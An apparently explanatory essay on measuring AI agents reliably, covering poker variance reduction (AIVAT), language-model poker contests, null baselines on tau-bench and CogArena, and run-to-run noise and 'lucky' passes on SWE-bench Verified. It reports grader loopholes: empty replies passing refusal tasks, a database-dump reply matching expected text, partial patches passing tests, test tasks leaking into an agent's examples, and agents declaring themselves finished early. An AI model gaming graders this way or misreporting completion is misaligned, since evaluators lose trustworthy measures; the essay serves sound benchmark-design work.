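| Score | High card (1 in 4) | Low card (3 in 4) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 8 | −2 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Corrected with the fair guess | 2.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
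| Corrected with the backwards guess | 11 | −3 | 0.5 | 6.1 |

The bad guess adds noise but no bias. No guess can add bias, because the evaluator subtracts the difference between the guessed value and its average, and that difference averages zero over many deals. A perfect guess, of 8 and −2, would give 0.5 on every hand and remove all the noise. A player also can't improve her expected score by adapting her play to the method.

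Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em. It reduced the standard deviation by 68%, from about 13 big blinds a hand to 4, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by only 18%, and most of the gain came from knowing one player's strategy.

They also showed the effect of poor estimates in a miniature poker game where a skilled program played an opponent that called or raised at random. The value estimates came from games between two skilled players, so they were a poor fit for this opponent. Correcting for the skilled player's decisions reduced the standard deviation from 5.8 chips to 1.4, but correcting for the random player's decisions as well raised it to 1.8. All the averages stayed close to the true value.

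### When the correction can be trusted

The proof requires exact odds for every event that the evaluator corrects for. These odds are known for cards dealt from a shuffled deck. To correct for a player's decisions, the evaluator must know how often the player would take each action with each possible hand, which a program can provide but a human can't. If nobody's strategy is known, AIVAT reduces to an older method that corrects only for the cards.

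The value estimates must also be fixed before anyone looks at the hands, because an evaluator who chooses them afterwards can give the player any score he likes. In the toy example, suppose he sees a single deal, in which the high card comes, and then decides that a high card is worth −100 chips and a low card 0. By those estimates the player was unlucky by 75 chips, and her corrected score is 83.

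Kim and Sandholm did this on a larger scale, using 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played against five human professionals at a time. They tuned the value estimates to those same hands. With one set of estimates, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other sets, they could make any player appear to have won or to have lost, in either case with overwhelming statistical significance. They know of no published result with this fault and stress that the original analysis of Pluribus was correct.

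AIVAT was used on a real contest when DeepStack played about 44,000 hands against professionals. DeepStack won 49.2 bb/100 by the chip count, more than four standard errors above zero. Its AIVAT-corrected win rate was 48.6 bb/100, more than twenty standard errors above zero. The win was therefore convincing without the correction, but with it far fewer hands would have been enough. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by about 85%, more than in the simulations of Burch and colleagues, probably because DeepStack's value estimates were better.

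Pluribus lost 7.0 bb/100 by chip count, with a standard error of 8.8, but won 4.8 bb/100 after the AIVAT correction, with a standard error of 2.5. The two results are compatible because the 95% confidence interval for the raw result runs from a loss of about 24 to a win of about 10. The corrected win rate is 1.92 standard errors above zero, which is enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level but just short of the 1.96 needed for a two-sided test. The evidence that Pluribus is a winning player is therefore much weaker than the evidence for DeepStack.

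None of these methods corrects for the choice of opponents. Brown and Sandholm point out that the professionals who played against DeepStack did not specialise in the two-player game, whereas those who played against Libratus did.

### Contests between language models

Since 2025 several groups have had language models play poker against each other. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes an early contest held by PokerBattle.ai. Nine models played for five days with big blinds of $20, and OpenAI's o3 won. Each model played 3,799 hands, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. o3 made $36,691, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with $33,641.

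o3 beat Claude by only 0.04 big blinds a hand. If σ was 10, the standard error of that difference was about 0.23, so the order of the top two could easily be chance, although TechRadar attributes o3's win to consistent play. There is stronger evidence that o3 was better than its average opponent, because its profit was about three standard errors above zero. That figure is biased upward because o3 was the best of nine players, and it would be smaller if σ was higher, which it may have been.

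Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ran 20,000 hands with 17 models at ten-seat tables, or about 12,000 hands per model if they shared the seats evenly. GPT-5.2 came first, but with so few hands, its marginal lead over two cheaper models is weak evidence that it plays better.

*Poker Arena* (2026) had seven models play 50 short tournaments, 1,000 hands in all. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 15,730 chips ahead. Judging by the spread of its results between tournaments, luck would typically move that total by about 5,100 chips either way. Its win is therefore about three standard deviations from zero and probably not chance, even allowing for its being the best of seven models. Grok 4 came second with a gain of 3,705 chips, which is well within the range of luck. The totals of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-max and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also within that range, so their order is little evidence of skill.

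Playing more hands is expensive. *PokerSkill* (2026) puts the cost of a leading language model at $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, so 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each model tested. It instead used 5,000 hands with AIVAT, which it estimates were as precise as 150,000 without it. AIVAT works well here because the language models play a poker program whose strategy is known. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), which provides that opponent, claims a smaller, tenfold reduction in the number of hands needed. All the language models it tested played far worse than the program. When language models play each other, neither strategy is known, and correcting for the cards alone would save only about a third of the hands.

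The largest contest, run for Kaggle's Game Arena, used duplicate dealing instead. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each pair of ten models play 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. They knew of no earlier language-model benchmark that used duplicate dealing, though Softmax has also built a poker environment that deals in duplicate pairs.

Each pair of models played every 100-hand sequence twice, with the cards swapped the second time. Within a sequence, a model saw the full history of play, including its opponent's private cards after each hand. Each sequence started with no history from earlier ones. Carrying the history over to the mirrored sequence would have ruined the control for card luck.

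| Model | bb/100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | 30 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 |

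The first and last places are clearly not due to chance, and neither is the gap between the models that won money and those that lost it, but the order of several models in between could be. For example, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put Grok 4 in a top tier and Claude Opus 4.5 in a middle one, but the two models' results differ by only about 1.4 standard errors.

Grok 4's average also depends heavily on which opponents it played. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It might have ranked lower in a field without GPT-5 mini, no matter how many hands the models played.

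Playing style would have been a poor way to tell strong players from weak ones. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both put money into about 90% of pots or more, yet GPT-5.2 finished first and GPT-5 mini last. The size of GPT-5 mini's loss is more informative. A player who folds every hand alternates between losing half a big blind and a whole one, which averages 75 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). GPT-5 mini lost 95 bb/100, so it would have done better by folding every hand.

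## What a program that does nothing, or presses keys at random, can score

In poker, a player who always folds is a null agent, and its known rate of loss made GPT-5 mini's result easier to judge. A program that does nothing or acts at random can give testers of AI agents a similar baseline, and it costs little to run because it never calls a language model. But testers rarely use one. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found that only one reported the score of a trivial agent.

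### An empty reply to an airline customer

τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, tests whether an AI agent can do customer service. A language model plays the customer. The agent gets the company's rules and some tools for looking up and changing bookings in a database. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable, and refuse.

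The benchmark's paper, *τ-Bench*, explains that the grader compares the final database with the state an annotator marked as correct. For some tasks, it also looks for particular text in the agent's replies. When the agent should refuse, the correct final state is an unchanged database, and often no text is required. An agent that returns an empty message leaves the database unchanged, so it passes the refusal tasks that require no text.

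Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. That is 19 of the 50 airline tasks and 7 of the 115 retail tasks, based on the task counts in systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. An agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

The do-nothing agent always passes those 19 airline tasks and never passes the other 31, so the likelihood ratio of a pass on any of the 19 can't exceed 1. The overall score is hard to interpret because it mixes the two groups. GPT-4o's 35% comes to 17 or 18 tasks, which could all have been refusals or could all have required it to change a booking correctly. So its score doesn't show that it was worse than a program that does nothing.

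Repeating the tasks makes the comparison more misleading. τ-bench also reports pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% for any *k*, while the scores of real agents, whose results vary between attempts, fall as *k* rises.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the capability under test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

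The do-nothing agent is hard to classify because the paper's introduction uses it as an example of poor task validity, but the detailed assessment marks τ-bench down under outcome validity. The checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity.

Whether the task or the grader is at fault depends on what counts as success. If success only means that the database ends up correct, the grader is accurate and the task is too easy. If the customer must also get a correct refusal, the task is fine and the grader is passing failures. The second definition seems better because airlines don't want an agent that ignores customers. It also leads to a simpler repair, which is to keep the tasks and have the grader check more of what the agent did.

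WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has a similar fault. Some of its questions have no answer, and the language model that grades the responses to them marks an empty reply as correct.

### Whether refusing is a skill

One could reply that the benchmark is right to reward an unchanged database, because customers can be persistent and an agent that gives refunds against the rules does more harm than one that says nothing.

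There is some evidence that agents find this hard. Princeton University's leaderboard for the original tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists 26 results, and 13 of them are below the 38% that an empty reply scores. The lowest is 10%, from an agent that used DeepSeek R1. That agent passed five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an empty reply passes. Presumably it changed bookings that it should have left alone, which a benchmark without refusal tasks would not detect.

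But passing a refusal task is no evidence that an agent can follow the rules, although failing one is evidence that it can't. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the same work, Zhu contrasts a true success, in which the agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and refuses, with the false success of an empty reply. A better observable would be whether the agent looked up the right ticket, then told the customer no and gave the correct reason. This might fail a few capable agents, such as one that skips the lookup because the customer has already mentioned the type of ticket.

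A grader that only checks whether the expected text appears somewhere in the reply can pass an agent that hasn't done the task. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replied with the entire database, and a grader of this kind passed it on 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

An agent could also look up every ticket and then refuse everybody. To catch this, a tester could write the tasks in pairs, in which two customers make identically worded requests but only one has a refundable ticket. The agent scores only if it refunds that customer and refuses the other. An agent that does nothing, refuses everybody or refunds everybody would score zero, and one that decides by tossing a coin would score 25%. An agent that is right 90% of the time on each ticket would score 81%. The two-trap tube works the same way, because a rule that ignores the relevant difference can't get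 both sides right.

### The benchmark in 2026

According to Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, which also include wrong answer keys and contradictory rules. The Princeton team now takes its main results from the curated set on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves those tasks out. In December 2025 it also removed one kind of agent from the older leaderboard, because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

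Sierra has since adopted many corrections from outside users in a new version, τ³-bench, released on 18 March 2026 according to Barres, one of its developers. Sierra also reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in the older domains, including the airline one. Scores this high can't come only from tasks that an empty reply passes. There are 19 such tasks among the original 50, so an agent that passed 80%, or 40 tasks, would have passed at least 21 of the other 31.

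Even with corrected answer keys, an agent that does nothing can still pass the tasks that call for a refusal, because the correct final state for those tasks is an unchanged database. Running that agent on the current version is the simplest way to find the floor, and its score should be published next to the models' scores.

### Ten psychology experiments in a browser

In a psychology experiment that requires a key press on every trial, a program that does nothing produces no data, so a more useful null agent presses keys at random. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such an agent as the floor for a benchmark of ten experiments that AI agents complete in an ordinary web browser, as human volunteers do. The tasks include judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, picking out phishing emails, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and deciding who should survive a car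 accident.

The benchmark scores each session from 0 to 1 at three levels:

- *Completion* is the share of five checks that the session passes, such as whether the agent reached the end and gave valid responses.
- *Accuracy* compares the agent with the people in the original studies. If the agent's result is *x*, and the human results have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is Φ((*x* − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent that matches the average person scores 0.5.
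- *Behavioural alignment* measures whether the agent's data contain the behavioural signatures of the experiment. A signature earns 1 if a statistical test finds it at *p* < 0.05, 0.5 if the effect has the right direction but isn't significant, and 0 otherwise.

A *behavioural signature* is a pattern in choices, errors or response times that people reliably produce in a particular experiment. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word RED is in blue ink than in red ink. An agent could name every colour correctly without this delay. When Clever Hans was tested blind, his answers were too high, which was a signature of a horse waiting for a cue to stop.

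Alex Taylor, who studies New Caledonian crows, and his co-authors argue for comparing animals, people and machines by such signatures, because many different processes can lead to the same success but tend to produce different errors and biases. CogArena tests 39 signatures, about four per experiment.

The composite score runs from 0 to 100, with completion weighted at 15%, accuracy at 35% and signatures at 50%. Two experiments have no accuracy score because they mainly record preferences, so their composite scores divide that 35% between completion and signatures.

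### What random key presses earn

Fernandez and colleagues ran their random agent and four inexpensive models ten times each on every experiment. In the table, the models' accuracy and signature scores are averages over the sessions with enough data to test at least half of the signatures by weight. Their completion and composite scores cover all sessions.

| Level | Random agent | Four models |
|---|---|---|
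| Completion | 1.000 | 0.750 on average |
| Accuracy | 0.159 | 0.345 on average |
| Signatures | 0.184 | 0.490 on average |
| Composite | 31.31 | 26.4 to 58.6 |

Completion is not evidence of ability, because a script that presses a key on every trial always reaches the end. The best model's completion rate was only 0.936. Of the 233 model sessions that failed a completion check, 191 ended because the agent declared itself finished while the experiment was still running.

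This explains why Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a composite of 26.4, below the random agent's 31.31. Slightly more than half of the random agent's composite, about 16.6 points, is credit for finishing, and Qwen often quit early. On signatures alone, Qwen averaged 22.8 out of 100 over all its sessions, and the random agent averaged 18.4. In the 41 sessions that had enough data, Qwen's composite was 48.3, similar to two other models' composites. As with GPT-4o on τ-bench, a score below the floor therefore doesn't prove that a model has less of the relevant ability than the random agent.

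In the foraging experiment, the participant harvests a patch whose yield keeps falling and must decide when to move to another. All four models scored below the random agent, even in the sessions with enough data. The models stayed on 96% of decisions, which is far too often, and the random agent earned more because its key presses made it leave more often. A null agent's score measures what one kind of incompetence earns, and a consistently wrong strategy can score lower.

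Fernandez and colleagues attribute the random agent's nonzero signature score to a few tests reaching significance by chance. But the agent passed only 15 of 384 tests outright, which accounts for roughly a fifth of its score of 0.184. The rest must come from the half marks given for effects in the right direction, which random data will often produce. Counting only significant results would lower the floor considerably.

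### Auditing the signatures

The random agent also served as a health check. After its first runs, Fernandez and colleagues revised four signatures that it had passed too easily:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the original signature required only that the agent cooperate at least some of the time, which random play nearly always does. They replaced it with one that requires cooperation in more than half of the rounds after the opponent has cooperated.
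- In a game about combining elements to discover new ones, they tightened two signatures by raising the thresholds to the best that random play achieved.
- They dropped a third signature from that game, a supposed preference for elements that open up many combinations. Random play used those elements often for mechanical reasons, so the test came out positive without any preference.

They then report that the random agent's pass rate was below 50% on every signature, and conclude that the benchmark can discriminate. This criterion is too weak to support that conclusion, because each signature had only about ten random sessions. If the random agent's true pass rate on a signature were 40%, it would still pass fewer than five sessions out of ten 63% of the time, and if the true rate were 30%, 85% of the time. A signature that the random agent passes 40% of the time would discriminate poorly,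 because even if capable agents always passed it, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.5.

The counts are more reassuring than the criterion. The random agent passed 3.9% of all its tests, about what you'd expect with a 5% threshold, and never passed any signature more than twice. The tests therefore seem sound on average, but it is hard to be sure of any one of them. Two passes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and even none in ten doesn't rule out a rate of 25%. The random agent is a simple script, so running it for a few hundred more sessions would be an easy way to find out whether each test is sound.

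More sessions would not fix a different weakness, which is that the random agent chooses each key independently of the last one. Language models often settle into a habit and repeat it for many trials. If the repeated choice happens to be the right one for a while, an ordinary significance test may see a real effect where there is only a streak. To allow for this, Fernandez and colleagues replace the number of trials *n* in their tests of proportions with an effective number:

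*n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The correlation between successive trials, ρ, was 0.75 or more in a tenth of the cases, and at 0.75 a run of 100 trials counts as only 14 independent ones. Repeating all the tests with another method that allows for streaks changed 5.5% of the grades and slightly increased the models' lead over the random agent. Streaks therefore don't seem to explain the main result. A null agent that picks a key and presses it repeatedly for a random number of trials would test this directly.

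### When a missing signature is not evidence

A discriminator can also fail to fire for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Fernandez and colleagues separate signatures that are absent from those that a session can't test. In their prisoner's dilemma, the opponent copies the agent's previous move, so an agent that always cooperates never meets a defection and the session can't show how it would respond to one. CogArena leaves such signatures out of a session's average instead of scoring them zero. Across the four models, 32% of the signature observations were untestable, mostly because the agent stopped early or gave the same response throughout.

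One signature could not be tested because it used only four trials. Even a perfect result on four trials has a 1 in 16 probability of arising by chance, which is above the 5% threshold, so the signature was removed. Another, the preference for saving people who cross the road legally, has six trials, and an agent must make the expected choice in all six to pass. In the original study, people made that choice 68% of the time. Someone with exactly that preference would pass only 10% of the time (0.68⁶), so failing is almost no evidence that an agent lacks the preference.

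Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that no human has completed their versions of the experiments, so the hit rates have not been checked on people. They make this their first priority for the next release. Until then, the benchmark has a measured floor but no positive control. The inverted trap went wrong because it lacked one. The risk is probably smaller here because the signatures come from well-established experiments, but the six-trial test shows that changes in the design can matter.

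Fernandez and colleagues also checked whether the models used what they saw by repeating four experiments with only the page's text and no screenshots. Composite scores fell by 31% to 53%, and three of the four drops were statistically significant. If the models needed screenshots only to see the stimuli, scores should have fallen much more in the two experiments with images than in the two whose content was already in the text. The average drops were similar, at 48% and 40%. The researchers conclude that the models probably used the screenshots mostly to navigate the page. A sham control that kept the screenshots but blanked out the stimulus would separate the two uses.

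### Motion without moving pictures

The experiment with moving dots has a more basic problem, because the models received one screenshot at a time and a single screenshot contains no motion. The dots move for two seconds, some fraction of them in the same direction, and people answer faster when that fraction is larger. The models showed this pattern in none of 21 testable sessions, but that failure doesn't show whether they can perceive motion.

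The same fact makes the models' successes suspicious. If the screenshots carry no information about direction, the experiment is in effect a negative control, and the models should do no better than chance. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored significantly above chance in 9 of its 10 sessions. Fernandez and colleagues also ran a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, once on each experiment. Its published scores on the dots imply an accuracy score of about 0.91, far above the average person's 0.5.

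Something other than a single still image must have helped. Perhaps the software captured several screenshots while the dots were moving, or the page revealed the answer some other way. Until someone finds the cue, high scores in this experiment are poor evidence that a model can see motion. An experimenter could look for it by rerunning the sessions with every dot moving at random and the rest of the page unchanged. A model that still matched the direction recorded in the page's code would be getting the answer from something other than the dots.

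### Capacities and biases

Only some human patterns are signs of ability. Fernandez and colleagues label 33 of the signatures as capacities, patterns that a good performer would also show. For instance, accuracy should rise when more of the dots move together, because the task becomes easier. The other six are biases, either departures from the best strategy or preferences that no theory of good performance requires, such as wanting to save the young before the old.

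In the sessions with enough data, the models showed the capacities in 31% of the testable cases and the biases in 66%. Averaging the two overstates what the models can do, so Fernandez and colleagues advise basing claims about ability on the capacities alone. Every testable model session showed a preference for saving more lives, so asking about this would not help researchers distinguish AI agents from people and keep the agents out of online surveys.

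The 31% for capacities is still well above the random agent's 4%, but results varied widely between capacities. The models distinguished phishing emails from genuine ones in 36 of 40 sessions, while the random agent did so in none of ten. The models did not recognise pictures seen earlier at better than chance in any of 25 testable sessions, while the random agent did so in one of ten.

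## Coding agents that pass the tests by trial and error

Random edits to code will almost never fix a real bug, so blind guessing is less of a problem in programming benchmarks than in tasks that need only a key press. But a language model can reach a working fix after many false starts. If the benchmark records only the result, such a run counts as much as one in which the agent found the cause and repaired it. Researchers have tried to tell the two kinds of run apart by repeating the task to see how often the agent succeeds and by examining the steps it took.

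Large trials have tested both methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent gets a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it. The agent's change to the code, called a *patch*, must pass two sets of tests that the agent doesn't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works.

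### Ten runs of the same agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested six agents, each pairing one of three models with one of two *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model search, edit and run code. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times at its usual *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next word, and ten times at temperature zero. The six agents made 60,000 attempts in total.

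Under identical settings, an agent's best run scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than its worst. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. This happens because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can slightly change the calculations. In one task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One run then continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first agent looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

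Many papers report a gain of two or three points from one run of each agent, which could easily be noise. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs that each of two agents needs:

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs and δ is the difference to detect. The formula resembles the one for poker hands, but it allows for noise in both agents' scores. The 0.84 raises the chance of detecting a real difference to 80%. With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36.

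### pass@k and pass^k

More runs give a better average, but an average doesn't show whether the agent solves the same tasks each time. Two other measures do. One is pass^*k*, the measure that τ-bench reports, in which all *k* attempts at a task must succeed. The other, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of them does. If an agent has solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates are

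pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 5 of 10 runs, and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Ten of them contain only successes and ten contain only failures. So pass^3 is 10/120, or 0.083, and pass@3 is 1 − 10/120, or 0.917. (For a coin known to be fair, the values would be 0.125 and 0.875. Five successes in ten is only one of the results such a coin can give, and the estimates are right on average over all of them.)

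Two agents can have the same average and differ completely on these measures:

| Agent | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task in 5 of 10 runs | 50% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Solves half the tasks in all 10 runs and the rest in none | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first agent has an independent 50% chance of solving each task, while the second always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest. On 500 tasks, the first agent's total score would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points between runs, while the second agent's score would be the same every time.

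Real agents fall between the two. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average with one scaffold. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, so in a typical set of five attempts it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, solved 37.4% only some of the time, and never solved the other 47.1%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 below 1%. A stronger agent, Devstral-2 with the other scaffold, solved 49.1% of the tasks every time and 27.1% only some of the time.

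Retrying helped most when Devstral-2 ran at temperature zero with the scaffold that suited it less. Its pass@5 was then 24.9 points above its average of 35.4%. In their introduction, Bjarnason and colleagues call this a gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but their results show that it is the gap between average and best-case performance. The gap between best and worst can be wider, and for DeepSWE-preview it was 37.4 points.

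Devstral-2 averaged about 64% with the better scaffold. With the worse one its average was low, but it reached 60.3% when given five attempts (pass@5). The low average was therefore probably due more to trouble with the scaffold than to an inability to fix bugs, and pass@5 revealed ability that the average had partly hidden.

Pass@*k* can also give a high score to an agent with no capability. The blind picker in the file task would have a 64% chance of finding the file at least once in 20 attempts. Pass@*k* also depends on someone being able to tell which attempt succeeded. On a benchmark, the hidden tests show this, but a programmer with a new bug doesn't have them.

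As with the date-sorter, a high pass^*k* can come from a shortcut, and a low one mostly shows that the agent is unreliable. If the tests accept only correct patches, passing them even once takes some skill.

### Scoring the steps

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, judged single runs by their steps instead. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all with the same scaffold. For 47 of the tasks they had at least five passing runs, which their method needs. Those tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. The method, AgentLens, works as follows:

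1. Rules label each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before. Reading a file counts as exploration at first, but as verification once the agent has edited that file.
2. The software merges five passing runs of the same task into a reference graph. Runs share a path while their steps are equivalent, for example when two agents read overlapping lines of the same file, and branch where they differ. A run is never part of the graph used to score it.
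3. The software compares each run with the graph and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The score rises with the share of the reference steps that the run covers, how closely its stages follow the reference order, and its *coherence*.
4. Fixed cutoffs divide the passing runs into Ideal (70 or more), Solid (47 to 70) and Lucky (below 47).

Coherence is the share of stage changes that go forward, multiplied by the share of moves that are not *blind retries*, in which the agent repeats much the same action. Suppose an agent makes ten moves, of which six go forward, two go back and two stay in the same stage. If two of the ten are blind retries, its coherence is 6/8 × (1 − 2/10) = 0.6.

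The labels in the first step are sound. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps and agreed closely with one another, and the rules matched their consensus 93.8% of the time.

### The 122 lucky passes

Of the 1,136 passing runs, AgentLens classed 229 as Ideal, 785 as Solid and 122, or 10.7%, as Lucky. Further rules sorted the lucky passes into five categories:

| Category | Runs | What the agent did | Average steps |
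|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick fix and ran no checks | 3.2 |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated or cycled through attempts until one worked | 35.6 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests accepted | 12.1 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Kept searching far longer than necessary | 50.4 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Solved the task in a way missing from the reference graph | 15.5 |

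The share of lucky passes varied widely between models:

| Model | Runs passed | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% |

Few of these runs are clearly lucky successes in the sense used here. The method treats the 15 divergent runs as valid solutions, but their true number is uncertain because the rules put any run that fits no other category in this one. In Sahoo and colleagues' example of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 made the right edit at step 6, saw the tests pass at step 43 and then continued for another 57 steps. This was wasteful, but the agent had already fixed the bug.

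Skipping verification is risky, but it isn't evidence of luck. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, and Sahoo and colleagues describe it as skilled enough to find correct fixes but too confident to check them. Leaving out its minimal and divergent runs cuts its lucky share from 18.7% to 7%.

The brute-force runs are harder to judge. The agent can't see the hidden tests, so it can't keep trying patches until one passes them. It has to rely on its own checks or the project's existing tests, and using those to correct mistakes is part of a programmer's job. But 17 of the 42 brute-force runs contained no verification step, so those agents had little basis for deciding when to stop.

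That leaves the 41 incomplete fixes as the best candidates for lucky success. If the patches really are partial, they passed because the tests didn't check the rest of the fix, which is a fault in outcome validity. But AgentLens infers that a fix is incomplete mainly from the run's low coverage of the reference graph, and a complete fix that took an unusual approach would also have low coverage.

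### Whether a low score means luck

A measure meant to detect lucky passes needs testing on passes known to be lucky and passes known to be sound. Sahoo and colleagues had no such set. They chose the weights for their original score to separate passing runs from failing ones, and on the main data it did so with an AUROC of 0.766. This means a randomly chosen passing run has a 76.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failing one, where 50% would be chance. So the process is related to the outcome. But the result doesn't give the likelihood ratio of a low score among passing runs, which is how much more likely a lucky pass is to score low than a sound one.

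Another problem is that Sahoo and colleagues chose the cutoff using one score and applied it to another, where it has no particular meaning. On a separate pilot set of 278 runs, they found that 46.4 on the original score best divided passes from failures, and they rounded it up to 47. They then used 47 on a second score, which sorts passing runs into Ideal, Solid and Lucky. The original score gives its largest weight, 35%, to whether the stages come at the same point in the run (early, midway or late) as in the reference. The second score leaves this out and adds, among other things, ten points for passing.

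Without those ten points, every lucky pass scores below 37. Failing runs don't get the ten points, yet 54.9% of them score 40 or more. By this measure, over half of the failures had a better process than any lucky pass.

The paper's appendices show regression loops (falling back to an earlier stage) in 18% of Lucky runs and 48% of Ideal ones, and blind retries in 39% and 45%, although the abstract uses both, along with missing verification and disordered stages, to describe lucky passes. Ideal runs tend to be longer, which gives them more room for both. In runs that had blind retries, the retries wasted an average of 11.4 steps in Lucky runs and 2.7 in Ideal ones.

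Sahoo and colleagues found no correlation between a task's failure rate and the average score of its passing runs. If low scores marked chance successes, they should be more common among passes on tasks that agents usually fail, because fewer of those passes come from agents that can do the task reliably. The finding is evidence against reading the score as a measure of luck, but only indirect evidence, because the average covers all passing runs.

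There are two direct ways to check whether the passes labelled lucky were lucky. A lucky agent should pass less often when it repeats the task, and a lucky patch should fail more often under stronger tests. The main paper and its appendices report neither check. The robustness tests show only that the ranking of models changes little when the researchers alter the reference graphs or restrict the comparison to tasks that all eight models solved.

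The first task to check is one from the Requests library, which accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. According to the case studies, the agent never edited the library's source code in two of the passing runs. GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps searching. A patch with no source edit should fail, so either the logs or labels missed an edit, or the tests can pass without one. Submitting an empty patch several times would show whether the tests are faulty.

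Sahoo and colleagues say the process score should complement testing and human review, and warn that a high-scoring run may still contain a wrong or insecure patch. They also argue that process matters in its own right, because developers train new models on passing runs and may not want to teach them wasteful habits, and because an agent that works by repeated attempts is risky where actions can't be undone. Such an agent can also be expensive, since the brute-force runs used about 25 times as many tokens as the minimal ones. These are good reasons to measure waste and caution, but they don't justify the word "lucky". Sahoo and colleagues also have not yet tested whether training on high-scoring runs produces better agents.

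### Faults in the tests

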